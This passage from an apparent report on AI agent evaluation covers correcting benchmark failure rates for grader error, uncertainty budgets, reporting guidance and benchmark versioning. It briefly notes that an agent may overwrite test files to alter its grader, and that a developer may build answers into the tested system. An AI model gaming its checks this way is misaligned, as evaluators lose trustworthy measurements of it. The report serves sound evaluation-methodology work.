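Correcting for grader errors separately by task type can change the overall failure rate. In an earlier version of the example, the grader marked 28 of 500 short attempts and 66 of 440 long ones as failures. Correcting short and long tasks separately gives an overall rate of 9.0%, while using one sensitivity and one specificity for all tasks gives 8.5%. The grader seems less accurate on long tasks, although the difference between 7 false alarms there and 2 on short tasks could easily be chance. System B needs its own calibration counts because the grader may be more or less accurate on System B's attempts.

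### Known bias and remaining uncertainty

The *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* describes a standard method that scientists and engineers use to report how far a measurement may be from the true value. The International Organization for Standardization first published it in 1993. They first correct the measurement for every significant bias they know about, then state the uncertainty that remains, including the uncertainty of the corrections. An uncertainty budget is a table that lists each source of uncertainty and how much it contributes.

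For system A, the budget for the failure rate among scored attempts is:

| Source | Correction, in points | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Limited number of scored attempts | – | 1.19 |
| False alarms | −2.74 | 1.10 |
| Missed failures | +1.28 | 0.37 |
| Total | −1.46 | 1.66 |

Adding the corrections to the published 10.0% gives 8.5%. The combined standard error is the square root of the sum of the squares, √(1.19² + 1.10² + 0.37²) = 1.66 percentage points, so the 95% interval is 5.3% to 11.8%. Evaluators who publish only an ordinary standard error leave out both corrections and the last two terms in that sum.

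The budget also shows evaluators which extra work would help most. Here, that is labelling more successes or scoring more attempts.

Missing attempts are harder to include in this budget. If scientists know only that a quantity lies between two limits, the GUM allows them to treat every value in between as equally likely. For the 60 missing attempts, this would mean assuming that about half failed, which raises the overall estimate to 11.0%. That is hard to justify when only about one scored attempt in twelve really failed. It is better to report the worst-case bounds on a separate line. They are 8.0% and 14.0% if the evaluators trust the single values for the grader's accuracy, or 5.5% and 16.7% with the wider ranges used earlier.

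### Is a grader a measuring instrument?

Graders, like thermometers, can be wrong, and people calibrate both against something more trustworthy. The GUM's distinction between correction and uncertainty therefore applies well to a failure rate, though less well to the individual verdicts.

The GUM mainly covers physical quantities with essentially one true value, but an ambiguous task may have no single correct verdict. A laboratory can also trace its thermometer's calibration through a series of better instruments to a national standard. Expert labels have no such standard, so the record has to describe the experts and how they worked.

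Repeating a measurement helps less with a grader than with a thermometer. Averaging several readings reduces a thermometer's random error, but a test suite with a faulty test normally gives the same wrong verdict every time.

A grader's accuracy can depend on which AI system it is grading, and an agent may even alter the grader by overwriting the test files. Evaluators therefore have to measure its accuracy beforehand and check whether the grader was still intact at the end of each attempt.

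### What official guidance recommends

In January 2026, NIST, the US standards institute, published AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated tests of language models. The draft covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which invited comments until 31 March. International guidance from July still referred to the draft rather than a final version.

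*Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, describes many of the draft's recommendations. The draft recommends that evaluators quantify uncertainty, consider publishing results for each question as well as the average, and qualify their claims. It lists publishing transcripts of attempts as an emerging practice. Its advice on uncertainty draws on NIST Technical Note 1900, a guide to uncertainty in measurements of all kinds, so the draft is already connected to the methods behind the uncertainty budget.

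The Princeton researchers ask NIST to go further on grading errors, because these errors affect more than the failure rate. They measured how well agents could predict their own success on τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark. If an answer key is wrong, an agent that is rightly confident appears overconfident. When the researchers removed tasks with known grading errors, almost every agent's predictions looked better.

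*Best Practice*, a July 2026 document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives more detailed advice. The network's members are the European Union and nine countries, including the US and the UK. The document is for independent evaluators who run existing automated tests, and it leaves most questions about testing agents to other guides. It recommends that evaluators check a judge model against human judgements on a representative sample of outputs. It also recommends that they keep complete logs of the tested model and the judge, record the versions of the model and code, and document any problems and how they dealt with them.

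Canada's innovation department, ISED, published a related post by a member of the same network, *What information should AI evaluators share?* The post recommends publishing the judge model's version and prompt, and how thoroughly people checked its verdicts. It warns that a judge used to count refusals may consistently err in one direction. It also recommends that evaluators disclose any relationship with the developer, which would be useful to record.

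Compared with the record above, the guidance covers these fields:

| Field | NIST draft, as the Princeton comment describes it | International guidance | Canadian post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of planned and excluded attempts | Not mentioned | No | No |
| Dated rules for exclusions and reruns | Not mentioned | Partly | No |
| Grader version and prompt or tests | Settings in general | Yes | Yes |
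| Check against human labels | Not mentioned | Yes | Extent of the check |
| Number of each kind of grader error | Not mentioned | No | No |
| Results or logs for each attempt | Yes | Yes, kept but not necessarily published | No |
| Statistical uncertainty | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The "partly" entry refers to preregistration, in which evaluators write down and approve their plans before testing begins. The international document calls this best practice in its glossary but does not specifically mention exclusion rules.

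An evaluator who followed the international guidance could check the judge, keep every log and still publish a 10% failure rate with only an ordinary standard error. The logs would contain most of what readers need to count the missing attempts, but the guidance does not require evaluators to release the logs. Readers would also need the number of attempts planned, because logs may omit attempts that never started. Being told that experts checked 400 verdicts is of little use to readers unless they also know how many were wrong.

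### What benchmark papers disclose

Published papers often omit even more basic information. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) began with two reports whose scores for the same model on SWE-bench Verified differed by about ten points. The reports used different agent software, but after an afternoon of reading, Moghadasi and Ghaderi still could not tell which score to cite.

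They then examined the papers that introduced eight agent benchmarks and four older benchmarks with fixed questions, along with their public code. Each paper received 0, 0.5 or 1 in up to five categories, depending on how much it disclosed. The average was 0.38 for the agent benchmarks and 0.66 for the older ones:

| Category | Agent benchmarks | Older benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark version, tasks and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
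| Agent software and environment | 0.44 | Not applicable |
| Model settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Failures by cause | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Average | 0.38 | 0.66 |

The gap between the agent benchmarks' average and the older benchmarks' average comes mainly from cost, version information and failures by cause. Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that the category for agent software lowers the agent benchmarks' average, since the older benchmarks don't have it, but leaving it out would lower the average slightly, to 0.36.

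The last category is the most relevant to missing attempts. To get full marks, a paper had to name the causes of failure, count them and connect them to tasks. Only one of the eight agent papers did so. AgentBench sorted attempts into those that finished, exceeded the model's text limit, ran out of turns, used an invalid format or took an invalid action.

The exact scores are less reliable than the general pattern. One person scored each paper once, and the researchers acknowledge that a second person might have changed several scores. For OSWorld and MLE-bench, the auditor used only the abstract and the public code because the papers' web versions had failed to load, and so would have missed a table of failures in either paper. Without those two, the agent average is 0.40. The audit covered only the original benchmark papers, not later reports by developers who used the benchmarks.

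Even a report with a perfect score would not give readers enough information to correct its failure rate. The template has fields for the number of tasks, attempts per task, the grader's version and failures by cause, but not for the grader's error counts. It lists environment errors among the failures without stating whether they belong in the denominator. A reader could calculate how many attempts the evaluators planned but might not know how many they scored.

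The audit suggests that reporting could be improved with little effort. Moghadasi and Ghaderi found omissions but no false statements, and they recommend software that records the details automatically. For two existing agent programs, they wrote additions of about 30 lines that save a record at the end of each run. The same approach could save counts of missing attempts.

### When a benchmark changes

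A record applies to one version of a benchmark, so readers need to know whether old results remain valid after a repair. Terminal-Bench now uses three-part version numbers that tell them:

| Part of the number that changes | What the maintainers changed | What to do with old results |
|---|---|---|
| First (4.0.0 to 5.0.0) | Tasks, instructions, tools, or the agent's time and memory | Rerun the attempts |
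| Second (4.0.0 to 4.1.0) | The grader, for example a test that was too strict | Regrade the saved work |
| Third (4.0.0 to 4.0.1) | Details such as documentation | Reuse the results |

Version 4.0 needed a new major version number because the maintainers removed tasks and changed the resources, including a new eight-hour limit for every task. Regrading an attempt that ran out of time under a shorter limit would not show whether the agent could have finished in eight hours.

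The report should list what the evaluators saved from each attempt, because they can regrade only finished work that they kept. If only the grader changes, regrading takes far fewer resources than rerunning the attempts. For an agent, the finished work may include the files it changed and the state of its environment, as well as the text it wrote.

The international guidance suggests a similar numbering scheme but uses the last number for bug fixes. This could mislead users if the bug is in the grader, because correcting the tests can greatly change a task's pass rate, as it did for polyglot-c-py. Terminal-Bench would change the second number in that case.

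Its own scheme may have a weakness, because the maintainers change only the third number when they lock a software package to one version. If an earlier package update had already broken a task, some old results may come from the broken version, and users should check those before reusing them.

### Cost, secrecy and length

Labelling takes the most time of any part of the record. At ten minutes per attempt, two experts who each label all 400 attempts for system A would need about 133 hours in total. The network acknowledges that independent evaluators may have to prioritise, and says the best order is an open question.

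Evaluators with little money can still publish the counts of attempts, which their software can collect automatically, and state that nobody has measured the grader's accuracy. The next most useful step may be to check a small random sample of the attempts that the grader passed. One expert could check 50 attempts in about eight hours. That sample would be too small to correct the failure rate well, but it would probably expose a grader that misses many failures.

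Benchmark maintainers could take on some of the labeling by publishing calibration counts for several systems. If the counts were similar across systems, evaluators of a new system would need fewer labels of their own, though they would still need some to check that its counts were similar too.

The need to keep tests secret is a stronger objection to publishing the grader itself. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) lists 57 ways benchmarks can mislead their users. One is that a developer builds the grader or the correct answers into the system under test. The paper's scoring method gives benchmarks credit for keeping these private, but it relies on expert judgement about how much each precaution helps. Keeping the grader private conflicts with the Canadian recommendation to publish the judge's prompt, although the post containing that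 recommendation acknowledges that evaluators sometimes need to withhold sensitive material.

Evaluators should report the counts even when they keep the prompts or tests secret. Readers can't learn anything about the questions from knowing that 60 attempts are missing or that the grader raised 9 false alarms. Evaluators can also publish a cryptographic hash of the prompt or tests, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and give the file to an independent auditor, who can confirm that it matches the hash. ISED similarly suggests different levels of detail for the public, trusted organisations and the system's developer. Error counts matter more when tests are private, because outsiders can't look for faulty tests themselves as they did with SWE-bench.

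Readers may also miss the main result in a long report. To prevent this, evaluators can put the full record in an appendix or a data file and summarise it next to the failure rate: "System A failed 10.0% of 940 scored attempts out of 1,000 planned. Correcting for grader error gives 8.5% (95% interval 5.3% to 11.8%), not counting the 60 missing attempts." Software can check the file for simple mistakes, such as scored and missing attempts that don't add up to the number planned. Outsiders still need some way to examine the original attempts, because software can't determine whether the evaluators gave the right reason for an exclusion.
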